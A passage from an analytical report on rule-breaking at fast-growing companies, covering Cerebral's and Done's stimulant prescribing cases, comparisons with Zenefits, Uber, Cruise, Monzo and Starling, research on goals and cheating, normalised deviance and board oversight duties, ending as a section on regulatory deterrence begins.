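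PYMNTS's *Starling Blames Interest Rate Headwinds as Revenues Drop 6%*, citing the Financial Times, reported in May 2026 that Starling had finished its repairs and would soon start talks with the FCA about lifting the restrictions. The restrictions had by then been in force for more than four and a half years.

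## Cerebral and Done: prescribing stimulants online

Cerebral and Done were American companies that treated patients by video. They relied on doctors and nurse practitioners to refuse stimulants to people who did not need them, whereas Monzo and Starling relied largely on software to turn away risky customers. Managers at Cerebral and Done tried to get the clinicians to prescribe more. Cerebral admitted its conduct in 2024 and avoided prosecution. In 2025 a jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, of illegally distributing drugs, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

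### The waiver and the subscription

Adderall and similar stimulants are a common treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They can be addictive, so American law restricts them tightly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Ruthia He sets out the rules. A clinician may prescribe a stimulant only for "a legitimate medical purpose" and in the usual course of professional practice. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an improper prescription also breaks the law. Under the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, a clinician must generally have examined the patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet.

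The US government declared a public health emergency over covid-19 on 31 January 2020. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) then waived the requirement for an in-person examination so that patients would not lose treatment. Clinicians could prescribe stimulants after a live video call, but they still needed a legitimate medical purpose and had to follow all other federal and state laws. Without the examination, more depended on the clinician's judgement during the call.

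Both companies charged patients a monthly fee, so they earned more from patients who stayed longer. Patients who signed up hoping for medication had little reason to stay without it. A clinician's decision about whether to prescribe therefore affected the company's revenue.

### Cerebral's 95 per cent target

In November 2024, Cerebral signed a non-prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024). Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company if it paid, cooperated and kept to the other terms. Cerebral accepted an attached statement of facts as true, so the account of its conduct below is based on the company's own admissions.

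Cerebral opened in October 2019 and signed up hundreds of thousands of patients. It began treating ADHD in February 2021. Most of its clinicians were contractors who earned $35 to $45 a visit.

The company tracked the share of patients on medication plans who received a prescription after their first 30-minute visit. The figure covered all drugs and all patients on these plans, including those who might not need a drug. It fell from about 95 per cent in January 2021 to 91 per cent in March. The chief executive, whom the statement does not name, believed that patients with prescriptions stayed longer. He told staff to get the rate back to 95 per cent, called this the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY", and used the rate in judging their performance and setting their pay.

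Some of Cerebral's leaders knew that no medical research supported a 95 per cent prescribing target. In July 2021 the chief medical officer told two colleagues that there were good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit, such as a patient wanting time to think or looking for drugs to misuse. The officer was also responsible for meeting the target, and that month joined three managers in calling 45 clinicians to ask why their prescribing rates were high or low. Notes for the calls gave 90 to 95 per cent as the best range and described the rate as "not supposed to be 100%".

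By December 2021 the prescribing rate had dropped to about 83 per cent. Cerebral then offered supervisors bonuses for raising it. It also told them to question any clinician who had sent more than 20 per cent of new patients away without a prescription, and to issue disciplinary flags where appropriate. Since the average clinician sent away about 17 per cent, one who was only slightly more cautious could be questioned.

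The campaign did not raise the rate. Some clinicians complained of "pill pushing", and managers partly backed down. Only two supervisors received bonuses, of $1,500 each, which Cerebral later reissued on other grounds. Clinicians largely kept to their professional judgement despite the target.

### The stimulant target

A second target, for the share of ADHD patients taking stimulants, had more effect. In October 2021 Cerebral's leaders found that retention was about 5 to 8 per cent higher among ADHD patients given a controlled drug than among those given another ADHD medicine, a difference the chief executive called "very significant". Cerebral began tracking the share of patients diagnosed only with ADHD who were taking stimulants. In November it was 52.7 per cent of 2,128 patients. Managers planned a campaign to raise it to 70 per cent within two months of starting, and eventually to almost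 100 per cent.

Between December 2021 and February 2022, Cerebral emailed more than 500 clinicians and asked them to review the charts of over 1,700 patients. It suggested that they either change the medication or amend the diagnosis to justify the existing treatment. An internal analysis of 800 patients flagged in one month found that clinicians had acted on 30 per cent of them. It concluded that 240 patients had received medication they otherwise would not have.

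This target had a medical defence that the first one lacked. Stimulants are generally the recommended first treatment for most adults with ADHD alone, so some of the 240 may have been better off. But the emails that Cerebral described asked clinicians to reconsider patients who were *not* taking stimulants. A programme aimed mainly at good treatment would have focused equally on patients who were taking them without a sound diagnosis. In August 2021, some clinicians had said they doubted that many of their patients had ADHD, and that people became very angry if refused a stimulant.

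Cerebral's pay arrangements also encouraged clinicians to prescribe stimulants. Before prescribing a controlled drug, clinicians had to check a database of the patient's earlier prescriptions. Cerebral paid them $10 for this check each time they prescribed or refilled a stimulant for ADHD, but nothing when the patient had a different condition. For a clinician earning $35 to $45 a visit, this added 22 to 29 per cent. The company also paid stand-in nurses $25 for each prescription for a controlled drug and $10 for any other.

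### Warnings inside Cerebral

Other failures at Cerebral look more like the banks' problems. It had thousands of duplicate patient accounts, which some people could use to get prescriptions from several clinicians at once. An employee warned that this was a serious safety risk, but Cerebral did not fully fix it until at least early 2022. At least one patient whom staff had flagged for misusing stimulants got more from several Cerebral clinicians. Patients refused a controlled drug could also ask for a different clinician and try again.

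In autumn 2021, Cerebral's chief executive relaxed the standards for hiring clinicians to keep up with demand. The share of applicants it rejected for lack of experience fell from 6–8 per cent to about 1 per cent. Its leaders acknowledged that this lowered the quality of its clinicians and restored the standards in early 2022.

In March 2022, while The Wall Street Journal was investigating, members of the leadership team wrote to the chief executive about a "growth at all costs" mentality. They told him that "clinical quality and ethics are not factored into decisions". Their concern was partly commercial, because they feared that insurers and staff would leave. Several of the practices they criticised had been running for months, and some of the company's leaders had helped to run them.

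Cerebral hired a chief compliance officer that month and dismissed the chief executive on 18 May. Two days later it stopped prescribing controlled drugs to new patients, except those being treated for opioid addiction, and it ended all such prescriptions in October. These were large changes, but Cerebral made them under pressure. Telecare Aware's *Chutes & Ladders* reports that the company faced a grand jury subpoena by June. Prosecutors gave it no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not reported itself.

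Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into Cerebral during the pandemic, Healthcare Dive reported. The statement of facts leaves out what they asked for and what the board knew before the dismissal, so it does not show whether the pressure began with the chief executive or with the investors. Cerebral had a clinical advisory board with several experts in psychology and psychiatry, but the company did not consult them before starting either campaign.

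Cerebral forfeited $3.652 million, less than 2 per cent of what it had raised. Prosecutors based the sum on the extra revenue from ADHD patients who received stimulants. They added a fine of $2.922 million, which was the same sum less 20 per cent for cooperation. Cerebral said it could not afford the fine, so prosecutors deferred it until the agreement ends in 2027. They will then waive it unless the company's finances have improved.

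By June 2024 Cerebral had agreed to settle a separate civil case over patients' privacy and its cancellation practices. The lawsuit also named Cerebral's founder and former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, as a defendant, according to JD Supra.

### Done's automatic refills

Ruthia He, a former product designer at Facebook with no medical training, founded Done in 2020. Its backers included Craft Ventures, F7 Ventures and Offline Ventures, according to Telecare Aware. *ADHD Startup's Founder Is Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Adderall Case* (Winkler, 2025, The Wall Street Journal) reported that more than 100,000 patients got Adderall prescriptions through the company.

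In June 2024, prosecutors indicted Ruthia He and David Brody, a psychiatrist who was Done's clinical president. They alleged that Done limited first appointments to less than 30 minutes and told clinicians to prescribe stimulants even to patients who did not qualify. After the first appointment, software automatically generated refill requests. Done paid clinicians by the number of patients they prescribed to each month and paid nothing for follow-up consultations, so a clinician who called a patient before signing a refill earned no more than one who just signed it. Ruthia He had written that the aim was to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up".

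California law bars ordinary companies from practising medicine, partly to stop unlicensed people from influencing doctors' decisions. Brody was formally the founder of Done's separate medical practice, but prosecutors alleged that Ruthia He controlled it.

Prosecutors summarised the evidence in two releases from the IRS, the US tax agency, which had helped to investigate: *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted in $100M Adderall* (2025), after the trial, and *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026), at sentencing. According to these summaries, Done paid some nurse practitioners up to $60,000 a month to sign refills. Brody said each refill took him 30 seconds. He prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 patients, about 60 each, without evaluating any of them or reading their records. Some patients went years without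 seeing a clinician, and refills continued for some who had been committed to psychiatric hospitals and some who had died.

Done also stopped clinicians from discharging patients. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn the company against prescribing to their children. When employees and clinicians raised legal concerns, Ruthia He said she would buy a luxury car for the "first person to get arrested".

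### What the jury decided

The jury deliberated for three days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Founder of ADHD Telehealth Startup Guilty of Drug Charges* (2025). On 18 November 2025 it convicted both defendants of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs, conspiring to commit health care fraud and four counts of distribution. The fraud was against insurers, which paid for the drugs after Done falsely claimed, among other things, that patients had already tried other medicines and that it screened their urine. The jury also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. Prosecutors had presented evidence that she deleted documents, told staff to use encrypted messaging apps after a grand jury demanded records, and moved operations to China.

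Each distribution count concerned one prescription for one patient. Brody wrote two of the four prescriptions, and other clinicians wrote the rest. Ruthia He wrote none of them, but the charges covered aiding and abetting, which lets a jury convict someone who deliberately helps another person commit a crime. A founder who is not a doctor can therefore be guilty of drug distribution because of how she ran the company.

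The verdict does not establish that every prescription Done arranged was improper. Prosecutors put the total at more than 40 million pills after the verdict and more than 37 million at sentencing. They also reduced their estimate of what insurers had paid from about $14 million to $12.3 million.

On 7 July 2026, the judge sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. Telecare Aware reported that Brody planned to appeal, but did not mention plans for an appeal by Ruthia He.

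### Access, judgement and unclear rules

Done defended itself as a way for people to get mental health care they could not find elsewhere, and that need was real. On the day of the arrests, federal health officials warned that patients who lost access to prescribed stimulants could face a greater risk of injury and overdose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* refers patients to that warning. Short video visits and simple refills also let each clinician see more people. These are good reasons for the waiver, and perhaps for 30-minute appointments, but they do not explain why Done refused to let clinicians discharge patients who were being harmed.

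Done also called itself a technology platform and said that clinicians decided what to prescribe. Federal regulations make the prescriber responsible, and Mintz, a law firm, noted that prosecutors were also pursuing other Done staff, including a physician and several nurse practitioners. But prosecutors presented evidence that Done refused to hire, or dismissed, clinicians who would not go along with its practices. Cerebral's first-visit target failed partly because its clinicians pushed back. A company that keeps only clinicians who go along with its practices faces much less resistance, and cannot fairly cite their independence as a safeguard.

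The complaint about unclear rules deserves more weight. No law set how long an ADHD assessment must last, and according to the IRS (2024), the case was the Justice Department's first criminal drug distribution prosecution of its kind against a digital health company's leaders. Ruthia He asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the prosecution was novel and had not shown that she intended to sell unauthorised drugs (Bloomberg Law, *Telehealth Founder Seeks Dismissal of Federal ADHD Drug Charges*, 2024). Judge Charles Breyer refused in January 2025, but stressed that his decision did not reduce what prosecutors had to prove at trial (Bloomberg Law, *Telehealth Founder Fails to Beat ADHD Drug Charges Ahead of Trial*, 2025).

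Another law firm's analysis, AGG's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, warns that prosecutors may now use subscriptions, automatic refills and clinicians' pay as evidence of what executives knew. Honest companies use some of these features too, so they still can't be sure where the legal boundary lies. It was much clearer for Done, whose clinical leaders had repeatedly warned of "legal consequences".

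### Why one company settled

| | Cerebral, by its own admission | Done, as prosecutors described it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up visits for ADHD patients | Required | Not required, and unpaid |
| Clinicians reluctant to prescribe | Coaching and possible disciplinary flags | Not hired, or dismissed |
| Response to press reports in 2022 | Dismissed the chief executive and ended controlled prescriptions | Continued prescribing and lied about its policies |
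| Response to investigators | Cooperated | Deleted and withheld records |

Prosecutors said they did not charge Cerebral partly because it cooperated and decided to stop prescribing controlled drugs. The two companies' conduct also differed. Cerebral put improper pressure on clinicians but still required them to see ADHD patients again, while Done set up its pay and software so that they would not. Done deliberately evaded the rules. Cerebral's misconduct was only partly deliberate. Its leaders knowingly pursued the prescription targets, but the duplicate accounts arose because a control had fallen behind the company's growth and managers were slow to fix it.

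Different prosecutors handled the two cases, one in New York and the other in California, so their choices may explain some of the difference in outcomes. The New York agreement contradicts itself about individuals. Under one clause, prosecutors agree not to prosecute Cerebral's officers or employees over the admitted conduct, but under another, the agreement does not protect any individual.

Cerebral was still in business in July 2026. In December 2025 a grand jury also indicted Done Global itself, along with a second company, Mindful Mental Wellness. By 2023 some pharmacies were refusing prescriptions from Done's clinicians, and prosecutors allege that Done set up the second company to get around those refusals. Telecare Aware had found no further news of the case by the time Done's founder was sentenced.

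## Why staff, managers and boards let it happen

In most of these cases, people inside the company knew what was wrong long before the authorities acted. A few had designed the shortcut, some had complained about it, and many just used it. Researchers who study misconduct blame demanding targets, shortcuts that come to seem normal, rules that nobody is responsible for, and boards that ask too few questions. Each explanation fits some of the companies well and others badly.

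### The cases side by side

| Company | Duty | Shortcut | Who knew | What the board saw | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenefits | Train and license salespeople | A program that kept the course timer running; selling without licences | The chief executive and sales managers; about 100 staff received the program | Unclear | State inquiries and BuzzFeed News; an executive told company lawyers about the program |
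| Uber (Greyball) | Let officials inspect drivers | Software that hid cars from them | The staff who ran it; the general counsel approved it | Nothing, Benchmark believed | The New York Times |
| Uber (self-driving) | Test cars safely | One operator instead of two, rarely supervised; Volvo's braking switched off | Engineers and operations managers | Unclear | A fatal crash |
| Cruise | Report crashes fully | Leaving out the dragging | Senior leaders and dozens of other staff | Unclear | City officials noticed it on the video; another agency told the DMV |
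| Monzo | Know its customers; turn away high-risk ones | Thin checks at sign-up; incomplete controls | Managers and compliance staff knew about the thin checks | The FCA's 2017 warning letter | An FCA inspection, then the bank's own review |
| Starling | Turn away high-risk customers; check sanctions lists | Untested controls; a search of 39 names out of 3,088 | The FCA had warned the bank about the search; some engineers had never heard of the VREQ | Incomplete reports | The bank found the faults itself |
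| Cerebral | Prescribe only for a medical need | Targets and bonuses for prescribing | The chief executive, chief medical officer and other managers | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal |
| Done | Prescribe only for a medical need | Automatic refills without follow-up | The founder, the clinical president and clinicians who objected | Unclear | Press reports and a federal investigation |

Ignorance explains little except in the case of the two banks' VREQs. In the other cases, someone with authority knew about the shortcut, and usually many people without authority did too. Yet no board uncovered any of these problems. Pollman (2019), in *Startup Governance*, noticed the same pattern in other start-up scandals. An engineer's blog post set off the harassment investigation at Uber, and a Theranos employee alerted regulators and The Wall Street Journal.

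Investigators mostly asked what the companies had done, and much less often what their directors knew, so conclusions about boards are less certain than those about managers.

### Targets

Zenefits and Cerebral both broke rules while pursuing ambitious targets. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) describes an experiment on whether a target can by itself make people cheat. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had managed in a pilot. A third group had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

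The students then marked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, and those in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. They believed nobody could check their answers, but the researchers had given each student a unique set of letters in one extra round, so they could match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning the student's name.

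| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Claimed nine words falsely at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Claimed nine when they had made eight | 15% | 34% | 48% |

Carelessness does not explain the pattern, because students with a goal overstated their results more often than they understated them, while those without one made both mistakes about equally often. Only one student took a dollar without claiming it on the answer sheet, so almost everyone who took unearned money first wrote down a false claim that justified it. Most students in every group did not cheat.

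The evidence is stronger for a goal with money attached than for a goal alone. The percentages in the third row stand for 6, 10 and 16 people. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase in cheating. On the stricter two-sided test, a difference as large as the one between the first two groups would arise by chance about one time in ten, compared with about one time in a hundred for the paid group.

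Two of the three researchers, Ordóñez and Schweitzer, later wrote a broader critique of targets with colleagues, *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), which argued that managers set goals far too freely and overlook their side effects. CBS News reported that one of its examples was the Ford Pinto, which had to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and whose designers put the petrol tank where a rear collision could make it explode.

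Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most closely associated with goal-setting theory, replied that this was mostly a collection of anecdotes, whereas hundreds of experiments had found that specific, difficult goals improve performance. They accepted the 2004 result but asked whether it was typical. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that it was not, but pointed out that most goal experiments give people no opportunity to cheat, so those experiments could not have detected cheating even if goals cause it. That is a good answer to Locke and Latham's appeal to the number of studies, but the evidence that goals cause cheating still comes from only a few experiments.

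Later experiments have given mixed results. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared three ways of paying people for a similar word game, and found significantly more cheating when pay depended on hitting a target than when people earned a fixed sum per word or competed for a bonus. Productivity was about the same under all three. *The Dark Side of Consecutive High Performance Goals* linked a series of high goals to cheating, on the theory that constant striving wears down self-control. When 23 laboratories tested that theory together in 2016, they found almost no effect. *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* (Keith, 2018) repeated an American experiment with 101 people and did not find the expected cheating, though people given rising goals thought them less fair.

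Research on dishonesty has suffered from fabricated data as well as failed replications. A much-cited 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. Nothing similar has emerged about the 2004 study, but a single small experiment in this field deserves less trust than it once did.

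*Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, revised June 2026) may explain some of the disagreement. Chao and Larkin studied the parts of a target system separately and found that a target alone produced very little cheating. Cheating rose substantially when the system also compared people with one another or put more pay at stake.

This fits Cerebral quite well, since its first-visit target came with comparisons and bonuses. The target changed the behaviour of the managers, who were accountable for it, more than that of the clinicians who wrote the prescriptions.

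The sales target at Zenefits made unlicensed selling more tempting, and the finding that people cheat more when they narrowly miss a goal may apply here too. Some salespeople had passed the exam and were only waiting for a background check, much like a student one word short of the goal. A breach is easier to excuse when the missing step looks like a formality. Schweitzer's team also expected goals to cause less cheating where other people can see the results. Zenefits eventually made that kind of change when its software began to block unlicensed sales.

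Evidence from real workplaces concerns neglect more than lying. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records at listed American companies with analysts' profit forecasts. Companies that met or just beat the forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* puts the difference at about 12 per cent. Heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending accompanied the extra injuries, as one would expect if managers had cut back on safety to meet forecasts, but this is still a correlation. Another study, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. Outsiders who demand results may thus also notice how a company gets them. A private company can face the same demands from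 investors with much less scrutiny of its methods.

Targets do not explain every case. Uber had its self-driving cars suppress braking for one second to prevent false alarms, and the FCA did not link either bank's VREQ breaches to a sales target.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. They found more damage after later flights, and each time they repeated the analysis and accepted a little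 more. Each safe return seemed to prove them right. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see a departure from a rule as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's own procedures.

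Something similar happened in Uber's self-driving division. The phone policy called for dismissal, but before the fatal crash supervisors dismissed only half of the operators they caught breaking it, so in practice an operator might only be retrained. Starling's staff apparently grew used to a sanctions check that raised no alerts.

Vaughan's explanation is hard to test because a researcher who knows the outcome can easily see each earlier decision as a step towards it. Organisations routinely accept small anomalies, usually without disaster. The presidential commission on the accident also put more weight than Vaughan did on pressure to launch on schedule and on managers who did not pass on engineers' objections.

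The theory also describes a slow process, which took more than four years at NASA. But Zenefits grew from about 50 employees to more than 600 in little over a year, so at least nine in ten employees had joined in that time. They had no older, stricter practice to drift away from, because the macro was how their new colleagues did the course.

In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argued that misconduct lasts when a company builds it into routines, so that nobody has to decide on it afresh, and when staff share excuses that make it seem acceptable. New employees learn the routines and the excuses together. They may be rewarded for joining in, start with something trivial and escalate in small steps, or face a dilemma where breaking the rule looks like the least bad option.

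A new Zenefits salesperson could encounter all of this within weeks. A manager sent the macro along with other instructions, and the salesperson's first wrong act was to leave a timer running. A salesperson who later had customers waiting but no licence yet faced the kind of dilemma that Ashforth and Anand describe. Uber's staff could cite "Principled Confrontation" to excuse hiding from inspectors as loyalty to drivers.

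Ashforth and Anand built their account from earlier research and case histories, and did not measure how often it holds. We also can't use it to identify a company that is about to break the rules, since honest companies teach their habits in the same way. But it suggests that rapid growth is dangerous because, when most employees are new, whatever the first few managers do quickly becomes normal practice.

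### Rules that nobody owned

Some breaches did not require pressure or excuses. Nobody was clearly responsible for Starling's VREQ, or for the combined effect of the safety changes at Uber's self-driving division. The founder of a small company may notice such gaps, but when a company doubles its staff every few months, each manager can reasonably assume that a colleague has dealt with them.

Hiring compliance officers late makes this worse. Zenefits had no chief compliance officer for about three years, and Cerebral appointed one almost two and a half years after it opened. Pollman cites a study of companies preparing to list on a stock exchange, which on average became serious about governance six years after they were founded. By that standard Zenefits and Cerebral were early, but they were late for their size. Zenefits had almost 1,500 employees before it appointed a chief compliance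 officer. If a start-up grows unusually fast and times these hires by its age, as others do, it will make them far too late.

Pollman thinks it is sensible for a very young company to spend little on compliance while it does not yet know whether anyone wants its product. That is reasonable for much of a compliance department's work, but it is a poor reason for an insurance broker to postpone licence checks, because even its first sale requires a licence.

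Hiring people with the right knowledge is not enough either. Monzo's compliance staff reported its weak checks, and Cerebral's chief medical officer recognized the medical objection to its prescribing target. But they lacked either the power to stop these practices or a reason to use that power.

### What boards could see

A director might have supplied that power. Pollman asks why venture investors so often miss or tolerate misconduct when they often have a board seat and a lot of money at stake. One reason is that each financing round has to value the company more highly than the last, or existing shares lose value and employees' share options become worthless. Directors therefore have reason to put growth first until a legal problem threatens a sale or a stock market listing.

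A venture capitalist on a company's board may supervise the founder on behalf of the company while also negotiating with the founder over the next investment. Founders of sought-after companies choose their investors and talk to one another. Bill Gurley, a Benchmark partner who had sat on Uber's board, said in 2018 that venture capitalists were afraid to challenge founders because a reputation for toughness would lose them the next deal. Many also have little time for each company. Pollman cites a count of 24 venture capitalists who each sat on at least nine boards, including one who sat on 18.

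Directors without such ties might do better, but start-ups have few of them. In a 2017 survey of 30 prominent private technology companies, only about half had any independent directors. Those who do serve often act as tie-breakers between founders and investors and seldom monitor either. They also have fewer warning signs than directors of listed companies, because start-ups have no public share price and report little publicly.

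*Venture Fraud* reports that start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88 per cent more likely to begin an alleged fraud than those where investors had control or shared it. The difference persisted when the researchers compared the same company at different times. Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4 per cent higher likelihood, perhaps because investors with small stakes rely on one another to monitor the company. A similar increase was associated with a ten-percentage-point higher share of investors who tend to monitor less closely than venture firms, such as mutual funds, hedge funds and wealthy individuals.

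Detected fraud is rare even at founder-controlled start-ups, where the rate is 88 per cent higher. About 0.067 per cent of all start-ups in the data began a detected fraud in any given year, and founders controlled roughly half of the boards. Together these figures imply about 9 detected frauds a year per 10,000 founder-controlled companies, against 5 per 10,000 others. Founder control may therefore be a useful warning for an investor with a large portfolio, but it is weak evidence about any single company.

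The researchers also found that governance had 5.6 times the predictive power of founders' characteristics. Three of them, Dyck, Fang and Hebert, conclude in *Venture Capital Has a Fraud Problem* that fraud is more than the work of "a few 'bad actors'". The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the characteristics the researchers could measure included education, age, sex and experience, none of which is a good measure of honesty.

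Founder control can make misconduct easier, and Uber fits this theory best. Kalanick controlled most of the board seats, and five investors acted only when scandals threatened the company's value. But Monzo, Starling and Cruise went wrong without founder control. British banks such as Monzo and Starling normally have independent directors, and Monzo's board had seen the FCA's letter. The problem at Starling was incomplete information, which a change in voting rights would not have fixed. Cruise belonged mostly to a large listed carmaker.

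Some experts think investors have more reason to care than this suggests. Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, says in Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law's Joe Grundfest and Mike Callahan Correct Common Misconceptions* that bad governance brings lawsuits, lower returns and days spent giving evidence. Lyu and Shen found that venture firms that had financed a scam start-up later raised less money from their own backers and screened and monitored companies more closely. This is better evidence of a penalty than the older studies of reputation, but it concerns scams in which the investors were victims. A fund that profits from a licensing breach is in a different position. Pollman says in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* that investors often arrange a quiet sale or closure for a failing company, which preserves the reputations of everyone involved.

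### The legal duty to look

American law requires directors to watch for lawbreaking. Most venture-backed companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts set the standard. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting legal problems to them.

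Delaware's Supreme Court settled the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors are liable if they set up no system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and consciously failed to oversee it. In either case, a shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, not just that they were careless. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a compliance system, even though it had failed. British law governs Monzo and Starling, but their directors would probably have won under the Delaware test too.

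The duty covers private companies as well as listed ones. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board had no committee, regular discussion or reporting process for food safety, the company's most important legal risk. Licensing was arguably as central to Zenefits, which depended on insurance commissions, so a board that never asked about licences might have struggled to defend a similar suit.

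Delaware law also forbids directors from knowingly breaking the law for profit. In principle, this applies to a board that approves an unlicensed launch as a business strategy, even if the service is popular.

In practice, directors of private companies have much less to fear. Only shareholders, not customers, can sue under Caremark. They sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Before suing, they must ask the board to act or explain why it is too conflicted to decide. At a start-up, the largest shareholders are usually the founders and investors who chose the directors, and many of them are directors themselves. Employees who own shares can sue, but they risk their jobs and have little information. Shareholders have a right to inspect company records, but they need some idea of what to look for.

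Benchmark's lawsuit against Kalanick illustrates how easily people overlook directors' duty to monitor the company. Benchmark complained that he had hidden misconduct from it as an investor. Pollman points out that Benchmark also had a seat on the board, and that the director who held it had a duty to help set up systems that would reveal such misconduct.

### Whether growth is really to blame

All of these explanations are based on companies that got caught, a limit that Pollman also acknowledges. Ambitious targets, a powerful founder and a small compliance team are common in successful start-ups, so finding them at Zenefits or Uber does not show that they caused the rule-breaking.

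Companies facing the same rules sometimes behaved better. About twenty others had obtained the California testing permit that Uber refused to apply for.

Old and slow-growing organisations break rules too. Volkswagen, founded in 1937, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner only during them. Like Greyball, the software detected an inspection and gave the inspector a false picture. Wells Fargo, a bank founded in 1852, wanted its staff to sell each customer eight products. According to Science Trends' *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, staff opened more than 1.5 million unauthorised accounts, and the bank dismissed over 5,000 people. According to Ethical Systems' *Goals Gone Wild* (2020), the bank's chief executive announced that it would drop all product sales goals. W. P. Carey School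 of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) gives the example of a public body, the US Veterans Health Administration, whose leaders met an aggressive waiting-time goal by creating a fake waiting list.

Comparisons of fraud rates give conflicting results. *Venture Fraud* reports that 0.48 per cent of venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million were engaged in detected fraud in an average year. An earlier study found 0.96 per cent among listed American companies. Start-ups appear to commit less fraud by these figures, but far fewer people examine their accounts, so more of it may go undetected.

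The comparison is fairer among newly listed companies, where the venture-backed ones faced more shareholder class actions. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for industry, size and growth before listing, so something besides growth seems to matter, plausibly weak oversight. The trend over time also suggests this. The share of venture-backed companies engaged in detected fraud rose from 0.11 per cent in 2003 to 0.67 per cent in 2021, while the rate fell at companies owned by private equity firms, which usually control the boards of the companies they buy.

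For breaches other than fraud, growth seems neither necessary nor sufficient for rule-breaking, but it probably makes several ordinary failings more dangerous. It fills a company with people who have never seen the rule followed, and it multiplies the number of customers affected before anyone notices the breach. Large compliance departments failed at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, and Zenefits had no compliance department for three years.

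### Warning signs

Six signs recur in the cases, and a director, investor or regulator could check for each before a scandal breaks. Nobody has measured how often these signs appear at companies that obey the rules, so they justify asking questions but don't prove wrongdoing.

- The growth plan has no matching plan for compliance. Zenefits decided how many salespeople it wanted without a reliable way to track how many held licences.
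- Staff lose money or standing when they say no. Cerebral questioned clinicians who sent too many patients away without a prescription, and Done paid nothing for follow-up appointments.
- Nobody can name the person responsible for a rule or produce a recent test of the control. A control that never stops anyone or raises an alert, like Starling's sanctions check, may not be working at all.
- The same warning appears in one internal report after another. Monzo's compliance staff described the same gap in 2018 and 2019.
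- The company removes a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong, and nobody assesses what now depends on the safeguards that remain. Uber took the second person out of its test cars while Volvo's emergency braking was switched off.
- People become careful about what they write down or volunteer. A Zenefits manager preferred to discuss the macro by phone, Done's staff moved to encrypted messages, and Cruise prepared an answer about the dragging in case a regulator asked.

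## What regulators did and whether it deterred

Regulators responded to these breaches with fines, suspended licences, limits on growth, outside reviewers, prosecutions of individuals and settlements that rewarded cooperation. Most of the fines were small compared with the money involved, and the other measures often cost the companies much more.

### What a fine has to outweigh

For a company that weighs costs against benefits, a fine deters if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If a breach would bring in $4 million and the chance of getting caught is one in four, the fine has to be more than $16 million.

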